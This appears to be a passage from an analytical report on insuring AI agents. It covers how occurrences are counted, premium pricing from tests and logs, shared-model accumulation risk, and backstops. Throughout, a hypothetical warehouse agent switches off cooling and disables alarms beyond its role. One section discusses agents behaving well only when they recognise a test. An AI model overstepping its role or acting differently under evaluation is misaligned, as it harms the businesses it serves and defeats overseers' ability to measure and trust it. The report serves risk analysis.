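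Assume the company's warehouse legal liability policy counts occurrences the way a CGL policy does. The warehouse policy has a $100,000 retention and a $1 million limit for each occurrence, and a $10 million aggregate limit. The retention does not reduce the per-occurrence limit, so the insurer pays up to $1 million of the loss above the first $100,000.

| Number of occurrences | Insurer pays on 400 losses of $20,000 ($8 million) | Insurer pays on 40 losses of $150,000 ($6 million) |
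|---|---|---|
| One | $1 million | $1 million |
| Eight, one for each site | $7.2 million | $5.2 million |
| One for each customer | Nothing | $2 million |

If the 400 small losses are separate occurrences, each falls below its own retention and the insurer pays nothing. If the 40 larger losses are separate occurrences, the insurer pays $50,000 on each, or twice the single limit in total. So if the choice is between one occurrence and one per customer, the company wants one in the first version and 40 in the second, and the insurer wants the opposite.

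The company does best in both versions if a court counts occurrences by site, because it then pays only eight retentions and each site's loss fits within its own limit. A policyholder that argues only about whether there was one occurrence or many could overlook this way of counting.

### Counting causes or counting injuries

A few US courts have used an effects test, which counts the injuries. In 1949 a federal appeal court applied it to an oil well that blew out and sprayed several neighbours' land, treating the damage to each neighbour as a separate accident. By that test, the warehouse company has had either 400 accidents or 40. The test fits awkwardly with the words "repeated exposure" in the standard definition of an occurrence, which allow one occurrence to cause harm more than once.

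Most US courts count occurrences by what caused the injuries, so they have to decide how far back to look for the cause. For liability policies, New York courts look back only to "the event for which the insured is held liable", according to *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), a Second Circuit opinion by Chief Judge John Walker. Walker gives the example of a contractor whose walls in two neighbouring buildings collapsed 50 minutes apart in the same heavy rain. The contractor was liable for its bad walls, not the rain, so there were two accidents.

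New York courts can also divide a short chain of events into separate accidents. In a 2015 case, a dump box on the back of a truck hit a motorway bridge and came loose, and further collisions followed. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) reports that the court counted three accidents, although they were related and close in time.

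### The World Trade Center

The best-known dispute about counting occurrences concerned property insurance. In July 2001 Silverstein Properties, which had won a 99-year lease of the World Trade Center, bought cover of about $3.5 billion per occurrence from about two dozen insurers. On 11 September hijackers flew two aircraft into the towers, 16 minutes apart. The loss far exceeded $3.5 billion, so Silverstein could collect up to $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence, or up to $7 billion if they were two.

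Only one insurer had issued its final policy by then. The others had agreed to temporary contracts called binders, and the courts had to work out what wording each one included. Silverstein's broker had circulated a form that treated all losses from "one series of similar causes" as one occurrence. The Second Circuit held that the attacks plainly fitted this definition, because both crashes were part of one coordinated plan. Travelers had insisted on its own form, which left "occurrence" undefined. The court found that the word had no settled meaning in New York property insurance, so a jury had to decide what the parties had intended.

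The World Trade Center attack was one occurrence under some insurance contracts and two under others. In spring 2004, the first jury found that most of the insurers before it had used the broker's form, under which the attack was one occurrence. That December, a different jury found two occurrences under the contracts of nine other insurers, including Travelers. *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision* (Pasich, 2005) valued that verdict at up to $1.1 billion for Silverstein. The Second Circuit upheld both results in 2006, which left Silverstein entitled to about $4.6 billion, according to Claims Journal (2006).

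Cozen O'Connor's *Insurance Coverage Observer* (2007) reports that the trial judge put Travelers in an awkward position by letting Silverstein question one of its witnesses about a California case in which the insurer had treated arson fires in four buildings as separate occurrences. Insurers, like policyholders, have no fixed preference for a high or low number of occurrences.

### The English unities

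When an English policy groups losses that arise from one "event" or "occurrence", courts and arbitrators often consider how closely the losses are connected in time, place, cause and, if people caused them, intention. *Reinsurance and the Law of Aggregation* (William, 2021) traces these "unities" to an arbitration over aircraft hijacked in 1970. The hijackers made a single decision to blow up three airliners at Dawson's Field, a remote airstrip in Jordan, and did so within a few minutes, and the tribunal found that this was one occurrence.

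The test has not made results predictable, and William concludes that the unities leave the result to "pure judgment". In a reinsurance dispute over the September 11 attacks, arbitrators found two events because there were two hijackings, and said that a plan cannot itself be an event. The High Court upheld their decision in 2013. In 2016 it upheld different arbitrators who had treated the attack as one event, grouping claims for workers caught in the debris with claims by people who said that inadequate protection during the clean-up had harmed their health. In both cases, the court asked only whether the arbitrators had made a legal error, so neither ruling establishes the correct count.

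Unity of place is particularly hard to apply to an AI agent. William gives the example of a cyberattack launched from Britain that causes losses across China, and points out that the cases do not settle whether the acts or the losses must be close together. The warehouse agent may run on one server while the stock spoils at eight sites. A court that looks at the losses could cite a case about riots at 22 Indonesian shops. The Court of Appeal found no unity of place there, even though someone had allegedly orchestrated the unrest.

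Unity of intention might depend on how an engineer built the system. If a central agent sends one command to all 400 rooms, the weekend resembles Dawson's Field, where one decision caused many losses. If the agent calculates separately for each room, the weekend is more like an English case about a railway operator that imposed speed limits across its network for three years after a fatal derailment. The court treated each speed limit as a separate event because the reason for each was the discovery of damage to a particular stretch of track. Both comparisons assume that software has intentions.

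### Which cause unites an agent's errors

The model's training may explain why the agent misjudges how quickly rooms warm up. But nobody would hold the warehouse company liable for training a model it bought, so under New York's rule the training is too remote a cause to count. The developer did train the model, so it can more easily argue that the training was the single cause. That argument might still fail in New York. In 2007, the state's highest court considered asbestos claims against General Electric, which argued that its failure to warn people about its turbines was one occurrence. The court counted each injured person's exposure as a separate occurrence.

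**A version update** is easier to describe as an event because it has a date. Suppose the agent ran safely for a year and began turning off the cooling the day after an update. The company's own fault would be installing the update without testing it. If head office installed it everywhere at once, that suggests one occurrence. If each site manager chose when to install it, there may be eight.

The company's instruction to cut energy costs is a plausible single cause if head office gave it once, to cover all sites. The insurer could answer that the instruction alone spoiled nothing, and that customers lost their stock only when the agent turned off the cooling in their rooms.

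That leaves **the agent's separate decisions**. A court that compared the agent to an employee or an outsider might treat each decision as the agent's own act, in which case 400 decisions could mean 400 occurrences. If the court treats the agent as a tool, the company made one mistake, setting up a machine badly, and all the losses followed from it. That makes a single occurrence more likely but not certain. If a haulier's lorry has bad brakes and hits three cars on three different days, the haulier has had three accidents, even though the same fault caused them all.

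A claim that the company supervised the agent badly might not make the losses a single occurrence either. In 2013 New York's highest court found several occurrences where a priest had abused one child repeatedly, over several years and in different places, even though the victim accused the insured diocese of supervising the priest negligently.

The agent's independence can therefore help the company establish cover in California and then make that cover worthless. If a court there accepts the agent's own decision as the unforeseen event that makes the loss an accident, the insurer can reply that there were 400 such events, each causing a loss below the retention. The court could reject this argument, because whether something unforeseen happened is a separate question from how to group the resulting losses. But a company with many small losses should argue from the start that the agent's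 behaviour over the weekend was one unforeseen event.

The number of occurrences may also change when someone at the company learns what is happening. If a manager finds the first spoiled room on Saturday morning and leaves the agent running, the company has made a new mistake. The insurer could argue that the later losses belong to a separate occurrence or, as in *Carter Lake*, that the company by then expected them.

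### Clauses that group related claims

E&O and cyber policies commonly treat related claims as a single claim, with one retention and one limit, but the parties can still argue about what "related" means.

In *AIG v Woodman* (2017), solicitors had released investors' money to the developers of two projects, one in Izmir and one in Marrakech. Their policy grouped claims arising from "a series of related matters or transactions". According to William, the UK Supreme Court required some real interconnection between the transactions. It grouped the investors' claims within each project but kept the two projects separate, despite their striking similarity, because they involved different sites and different investors. By the same reasoning, identical errors at eight warehouses may be unrelated. The company would need to point to something that connected them, such as the instruction from head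 office.

If 400 small losses are treated as separate claims, each can fall below the deductible, as happened in a much larger English dispute over pensions. Sales staff at the bank TSB had given poor advice to thousands of customers, and the bank's policy had a £1 million deductible for each claim, far more than any one customer had lost. The policy grouped claims that resulted from a single act or omission, or from a "related series of acts or omissions". The bank argued that the claims belonged together because they all resulted from its failure to train and monitor the staff. The House of Lords rejected that argument in 2003. As William explains Lord Hoffmann's reading, separate acts form a related series only if they combine to produce each of the claims. Bad advice to one customer did not contribute to another customer's claim, so every claim stayed below the deductible.

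A year earlier, a judge had reached the opposite result in another pensions case. That policy grouped losses that shared one source or original cause, and the judge accepted poor training of the sales staff as that cause. English courts read "cause" in such clauses much more broadly than "event". If an AI agent had given the advice, TSB's wording would probably still have left thousands of separate claims, but a clause based on the original cause might have grouped them because they all came from a flaw in the model.

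### Naming the unifying factor

Trout and colleagues think that tests based on closeness in time and place work poorly for digital losses, and that a common cause is hard to find inside a deep-learning system. They suggest that insurers consider stating in the policy what factor unites several losses into one. For example, a clause could state whether losses from similar hallucinations count as one loss if they all trace to one bad dataset. Product liability insurers already do something similar with batch clauses, which treat all claims from one defective batch of goods as a single occurrence.

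The dataset example would be hard for a deployer to use. The warehouse company has no access to the training data, and the developer may not know which part of it caused the error. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that exclusions raise a similar difficulty, since without proper logs it is often impossible to tell a fault in the model from a mistake in the deployer's setup.

A clause that relies on facts the company can record should be easier to apply. For the warehouse, it could read: "We will treat all loss at one site as a single occurrence if it results from the same kind of error, by agents running the same model version under the same instructions, within 72 hours." The weekend would then count as eight occurrences, and the insurer would pay $7.2 million on the 400 small losses. An insurer that finds this too generous could remove the words "at one site" and charge a lower premium.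 The payment would then fall to $1 million.

The parties could still argue about what counts as the same kind of error or when the 72 hours began. Reinsurers have had similar trouble with clauses that group storm or riot damage occurring within a set number of hours. But the warehouse company would know before the loss roughly how many retentions it might have to bear. The clause would not limit an insurer's total payout if the same model version fails at hundreds of other businesses, since each has its own policy.

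## Whether insurers can price agents that misbehave

Before an insurer sells the warehouse company any of this cover, it has to decide what to charge. It must estimate how often agents cause losses (the frequency) and how much each loss costs (the severity). Losses must also be mostly independent of one another, so that premiums from customers who have a good year can pay the claims of those who have a bad one. And customers must not become careless because they are insured.

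Leung and colleagues use a longer list of six criteria, which adds a limit on the largest possible loss and an affordable premium. They judge that false statements by AI systems meet all six, but that the failure of a major model provider meets neither of the two added criteria, nor the requirement that losses be independent. An agent that misbehaves falls between these cases, because the damage may stay within one business while the cause lies in a model that thousands of businesses share.

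### A premium for the warehouse

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The expected loss is the product of the three. Insurers usually estimate exposure from revenue or company size, but for an AI agent they could count calls to the model, much as some motor insurers record how customers drive. The next two factors adjust the price for the agent's design and the industry it works in. The accumulation factor adds a charge for the risk that one cause produces losses under many policies.

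With invented figures for the warehouse, the calculation might look like this:

| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | $400,000 | Average cost of an incident |
| Probability | 1 in 1 million | Chance of an incident per task |
| Exposure | 20,000 | Tasks a year |
| System | 1.25 | The agent can reach the alarm |
| Sector | 1.2 | Leaking refrigerant can injure people |
| Accumulation | 1.3 | Many other businesses use the same model |
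| Profit margin | 20% | Also has to cover the insurer's running costs, which have no term of their own |

The expected loss is $8,000 a year. The three adjustments raise it to $15,600, and dividing by 0.8 gives a premium of $19,500. If the company moves the alarm to a system the agent can't reach, the insurer might cut the system factor to 0.75, and the premium would fall by 40% to $11,700. Nuclear insurers have given discounts of up to about 40% for good engineering reports, and cyber insurers offer up to 25% for strong security.

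The insurer should not count the same safeguard twice. If it measured the probability of an incident with the alarm already out of reach, that probability includes the safeguard's benefit, and a further discount would make the premium too low.

### Tests in place of a claims history

A motor insurer can estimate frequency from millions of past claims, but the public record of AI incidents is much less useful. Trout and colleagues compared an index of incidents involving advanced AI with an index of its use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. But they warn that the data are noisy and cover very different kinds of event. The comparison also shows only how the rate changed, so insurers can't use it to estimate the probability in the formula.

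A falling average could hide growing harm from misbehaviour. Weil and colleagues expect models to fail less often through lack of ability as they improve, while harm from capable systems with conflicting goals may increase. The worst incidents also seem to be getting more expensive. Air Canada paid about C$650 for its chatbot's mistake, but AI companies now face wrongful death suits that Trout and colleagues think could each settle for millions of dollars.

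Even a good claims history would soon be out of date, because the length of task that coding agents can finish alone is doubling about every four months. Trout and colleagues would therefore estimate probability from performance evaluations, which simulate the agent's ordinary work and count its failures. For the warehouse, testers could run the agent through thousands of simulated nights in which an alarm interrupts its savings, and count how often it disables the alarm. They would repeat the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, because the agent and its safeguards change.

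Severity is easier to estimate, because spoiled stock costs the same whoever spoiled it, and insurers have paid many such claims. To estimate the worst case, Trout and colleagues would use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system do harm. A red team might try to get the refrigeration agent to shut down every compressor during a heatwave. If it succeeds, the insurer knows that a loss of that size is possible, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out, because another team might have found a way. The value of the stock and the policy limit are safer upper bounds.

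Insurers have priced a new technology with few claims before. Early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers sent engineers to inspect the plants, as AI insurers would send testers. But an agent's underlying model may be replaced every few months, and reactor cores were not redesigned that often.

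Measuring rare failures also takes many tests. Suppose an agent passes all 5,835 tests, the number ElevenLabs' agents took for their AIUC-1 certificate. If the tests are independent and resemble real work, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,950. At 20,000 tasks a year, a rate at that limit would mean about ten incidents a year. To support the one-in-a-million figure in the example, the agent would have to pass about 3 million tests in a row.

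Testing the situations most likely to cause trouble would take fewer runs. The insurer could measure how often the agent disables an alarm that blocks its target, then use the warehouse's records to estimate how often such alarms occur. This would miss any trouble nobody thought to test for.

### Whether a good score means fewer losses

Trout and colleagues include "which evaluation methods are most predictive" among the things insurers still have to learn. Insurers can reasonably use test scores to set premiums, but whether those scores predict claims will remain unproven until insurers can compare the two.

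Test results are the weakest guide to behaviour in use when an agent behaves differently once it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Mythos 5.1's low attack rate meant that the model was safer or that it had detected the test, and an underwriter given the same figure could not tell either.

The premium could be far too low. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Its measured failure rate is then a tenth of the true one. In the warehouse example, the true expected loss would be $80,000 a year, and the $19,500 premium would cover less than a quarter of it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that engineers had deliberately written to reduce emissions during official tests, but an agent might learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it.

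Comparing an agent's behaviour in tests and in real use would help insurers price it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to partner with cloud companies and model providers, which could supply records of the tools an agent uses, how often it takes high-impact actions and whether human approval steps are working. If the refrigeration agent disables alarms more often at customers' sites than in simulations, the insurer could find out before anyone is hurt. One warehouse may produce too few incidents to show the difference, but a provider can see the agent's behaviour across many customers.

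Those records are often poor at present. The actuary James Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, names two difficulties for underwriters: agents leave a thin audit trail, and the same agent can act differently each time. Insurers can price unpredictable behaviour if they know the odds, as casinos do with dice. But an insurer that can't reconstruct what the agent did can't work out the odds or learn much from a claim.

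### Pricing from the agent's own log

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing each combination of a customer, a task and the log of what the agent did. The same command can be harmless in a test copy of a database and very expensive in a bank's live one. Their method has four steps:

1. Software sorts each action in the log into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment.
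2. It scores how hard the action is to reverse, then multiplies that by a weighted sum of four other scores: how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when the action came in the task, and how clearly the log would tie a loss to it. Reading a file scores zero because there is nothing to reverse.
3. It combines the action scores into one score for the task, with extra weight on the most dangerous actions.
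4. It converts that score into a chance of loss, estimates the cost for this customer, and applies the deductible and limit.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a portfolio of 25,000 simulated tasks. A flat price for everyone using the same product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing by customer, task and log cut the average error to $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged financial businesses by up to $55,000.

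The size of the improvement depends on the simulation's design. For each task, the simulation first set the true chance of failure, then generated most of the log's risk scores from that number with a little random noise. The logs therefore contained close approximations of the true risks. The estimated and true risks had a rank correlation of 0.948, where 1 means a perfect match in order.

Real logs were much less informative. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the score had an AUC of 0.637, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen risky run above a randomly chosen safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more complex model that learned from the sequence of actions reached only 0.676. So the synthetic result supports using logs for pricing if they reveal risk well, but it can't establish that they do.

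The $569 error applies to prices calculated from the log of the task being priced, but the warehouse needs a quote for next year. An insurer would have to base that quote on past logs and hope the agent keeps behaving the same way.

Xu and colleagues also tested loss prevention by applying a rule to 1,000 real coding logs. The rule required a review, or a run in an isolated environment, only when the expected saving exceeded the cost. It called for intervention in 18.8% of the tasks and cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but flagged 51.3% of the tasks.

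Xu and colleagues used real logs, but they assigned a dollar loss to each one by rule and assumed how much of it an intervention would prevent. An expert accepted 295 of 300 sampled labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible, though the researchers accept that this doesn't confirm the amounts. The 72% figure is therefore evidence that the rule picks out tasks with large assigned losses, but nobody has measured how much money it would save a business.

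In one of their examples, a coding agent repairs some software and then changes a live customer database without a trial run. They estimate a 22.1% chance of a $29,200 loss, or an expected loss of $6,453. Adding some costs and a charge for the worst outcomes brings the premium for one job to $12,324. A business would be foolish to pay that when it could do a trial run first, and an insurer should probably insist on one.

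Accurate prices may also be too low to keep an insurer solvent. In one set of simulations with a modest charge for extreme losses, premiums covered claims and running costs only 23.8% of the time. A much higher charge raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers were willing to buy. The simulations left out the capital and reinsurance that a real insurer would have.

### Why the agent needs a defined role

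Xu and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents "are not insurable objects by themselves". In their view, an insurer can cover an agent only in a defined role, with a fixed kind of task, limited permissions and a record of comparable work.

They argue mathematically that the number of past tasks an insurer needs grows in proportion to the number of features in the log and to the inverse square of how much those features improve the price. If the features help half as much, the insurer needs four times as many tasks. Restricting an agent to a role limits the number of features, while an agent that may do anything on a computer has no such limit. For example, if an insurer takes five measurements at each step and the agent never takes more than 20 steps, there are at most 100 features.

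Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove nobody could price a general-purpose agent. The calculation also assumes that every task comes from the same stable pattern, so a new model version may force the insurer to start collecting data again. Their practical argument is stronger. The customer has to know which activities the premium covers, and a claims adjuster has to be able to check whether the agent was doing one of them.

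A misbehaving agent may not stay in its role, though. The July agents and the warehouse agent all had narrow jobs and went beyond them. A record of thousands of ordinary nights gives the insurer little information about the night when the agent does something new.

So a role makes an agent easier to insure only if something the agent can't change enforces the role. If the alarm runs on a separate circuit, the insurer can inspect the circuit and has much less need to predict whether the agent would try to switch it off.

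### When one fault reaches every policy

An insurer's losses normally become more predictable as it sells more policies. If every warehouse has its own small chance of a fire, the average loss across 10,000 warehouses barely changes from year to year. This is no longer true if one fault can affect all of them at once.

Xu and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let *q* be the chance of a shared failure in a given year, μ₀ the average loss per policy without it and μ₁ the average loss with it. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

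*q*(1 − *q*)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

This expression doesn't contain the number of policies, so selling more can't reduce it.

Suppose a shared failure has a 2% chance of happening, and the average loss per policy is $1 million if it happens and $10,000 if it doesn't. The expected loss per policy is then 0.98 × $10,000 + 0.02 × $1 million = $29,800, with a standard deviation of about $139,000. The table compares this with a case where each business has an independent 2% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses $10,000.

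| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss if failures are separate | If the failure is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $139,000 | $139,000 |
| 100 | $13,900 | $139,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,390 | $139,000 |

An insurer that sold 10,000 of these policies at $29,800 each would collect $298 million. If the shared failure happened, it would owe about $10 billion. Insurance regulators in Europe expect an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year, and the shared failure is a 1-in-50 event, so the insurer would have to hold capital to cover it. If investors want a 10% return on that capital, the premium has to rise to about $118,000, roughly four times the average loss, and many businesses would rather go without insurance than pay that.

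The insurer could cap its payment for a shared failure at $100,000 per policy. On the same assumptions, the premium would fall to about $20,000, but each business would have to cover the other $900,000 itself, in a year when its competitors and suppliers may face similar losses.

Nobody knows the real value of *q*, but it is a concern because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of enterprise model use. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. A similar update that made agents more persistent when blocked could reach thousands of refrigeration plants, warehouses and offices on the same day.

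Trout and colleagues point out that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. The software can switch to the backup if the main model stops working. But if the main model keeps working and starts disabling alarms, the backup may not help, since nothing would prompt the switch until someone noticed the damage.

A court ruling could also cause accumulation. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. If an appeal court decided that businesses are liable for their agents' acts as employers are for their employees' acts, expected claims under every deployer's liability policy would rise at once, even if no agent behaved differently.

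An insurer can pass some of this risk to reinsurers, but the same formula applies to a reinsurer that takes the same risk from many insurers. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this kind of loss across insurers. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently manage this risk with exclusions and with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. These measures keep insurers solvent but leave most of the risk with the businesses.

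### Careless customers, and careful ones who leave

Moral hazard can affect the developer as well as the warehouse. A developer may spend less on safety if its customers' insurers pay for the losses.

A retention, or a premium that depends on safeguards, gives the warehouse a reason to be careful, but neither affects the developer directly. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but it gets no better rights than the customer had. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for customers' wider losses. They argue that the provider must keep some of the liability, which makes sense because only the developer can retrain the model.

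The opposite problem is adverse selection, where careful customers leave because the price is too high for their level of risk. Suppose half of all warehouses keep their alarms out of the agent's reach and cost an insurer $5,000 a year on average, while the other half cost $35,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone at least $20,000. The careful ones drop out, and the price has to rise to $35,000 for the rest. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, low-risk customers likewise left, and financial businesses made up a growing share of the pool.

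Tests and inspections help the insurer tell careful customers from careless ones. They need not be very precise. In this example, checking whether the agent can reach the alarm would be enough. But the warehouse operator may know about a bad trial run that the insurer hasn't heard about. If the insurer relies on a questionnaire, it will attract customers who have learned from experience that they need cover.

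### Whether insurers make agents safer

Trout and colleagues hope that insurers will reduce losses as well as pay for them. Their best example is anaesthesia. Rising premiums in the 1970s led US malpractice insurers and anaesthetists to pool claims data and use them to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted these practices. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Many people credit the pooled data with a large part of the improvement, though they were probably not the only cause.

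Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers have improved security. Insurers competing hard for customers are reluctant to lose a sale by demanding better controls. Many did not insist on basic measures such as a second login step until ransomware losses surged in 2020 and 2021. Cover may even encourage crime, because criminals know that an insured victim is more likely to be able to pay.

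In reply, Trout and colleagues cite the quarter of large US cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums), which averaged 29%, more than 20 percentage points below the market. They think accurate pricing alone can't explain the gap, so better selection and safety advice must have helped. But they chose this group by its results, and some insurers will always have a better year than others, even if all of them give the same advice. An insurer can also lower its ratio without making anyone's computers safer, by charging more or turning away risky customers.

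They also cite a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose over four years by about 70% among insured businesses and by about 250% across the economy. This is better evidence because it compares losses directly. Still, the insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with, or insurers may have accepted only careful ones.

The security measures that cyber insurers learned to demand may not help much with AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, reports a study by Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. A second login step, for example, can establish who is using a system but not whether an authorised agent has made a sensible decision. Many of the incidents did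 not involve agents, so the figure is weak evidence about agent-specific controls such as limits on what an agent can delete.

Insurance doesn't encourage an AI agent to misbehave, which gives insurers one advantage they lacked with ransomware. But it could still encourage criminals to hijack agents to steal money, as it encourages ransomware gangs.

Cost may limit how much checking insurers do. Trout and colleagues expect detailed inspections to be too expensive for most small businesses, and suggest automating the tests and using AI agents to help with underwriting. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems can miss the same problems. An insurer that used one model to approve thousands of agents built on the same model would add to its accumulation risk. Checking the agents with a different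 provider's model would help, as would having people inspect a random sample of them.

Insurers may also prefer to limit what anyone learns about an incident. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some have helped customers hide damaging findings to protect them from lawsuits. A shared database of incidents would help all insurers set better prices, but each has a reason to keep its own data private, and customers have a reason to call a lawyer before an engineer. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to require reports of severe incidents.

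### Pools and government backstops

Ordinary insurance should be able to cover one warehouse's spoiled stock. Kenneally found that specialist AI policies mostly cover frequent losses of limited size. Very large or shared losses need capital from elsewhere. Trout and colleagues think private markets could provide limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion, and almost none above that.

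One proposal is for the leading AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would pay towards the others' disasters, so each would want the others to be careful. Nuclear operators did this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They inspected one another's plants, and operators with good results paid lower premiums. Serious incidents fell sharply.

An AI mutual would have only a handful of members, and three of them supply most of the market. That is too few to spread a large loss well, so the mutual's main benefit would be its inspections. Members would also have to show their safety problems to their closest competitors. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, could add some capital, but they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and someone would still have to estimate the risk before investors bought them.

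A government backstop could pay for losses above what private insurers can bear. Under the US scheme for nuclear accidents, private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Weil and colleagues would also require developers of some AI systems to carry insurance, and would expand punitive damages so that developers pay something in advance for disasters too large to compensate afterwards.

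The price of a backstop matters as much as its size. In the earlier example, suppose the government pays the $900,000 that each capped policy leaves uncovered after a shared failure. With a 2% chance of failure each year, this would cost an average of $18,000 per policy annually. If the government charges nothing for this cover, businesses have less reason to care whether they all depend on the same model. Trout and colleagues report evidence that the US terrorism insurance programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy, has created moral hazard in this way. The nuclear scheme, by contrast, has earned the government a modest net income. For AI insurance, the government could charge the $18,000, and charge less to a business whose alarms would still work if the model failed.
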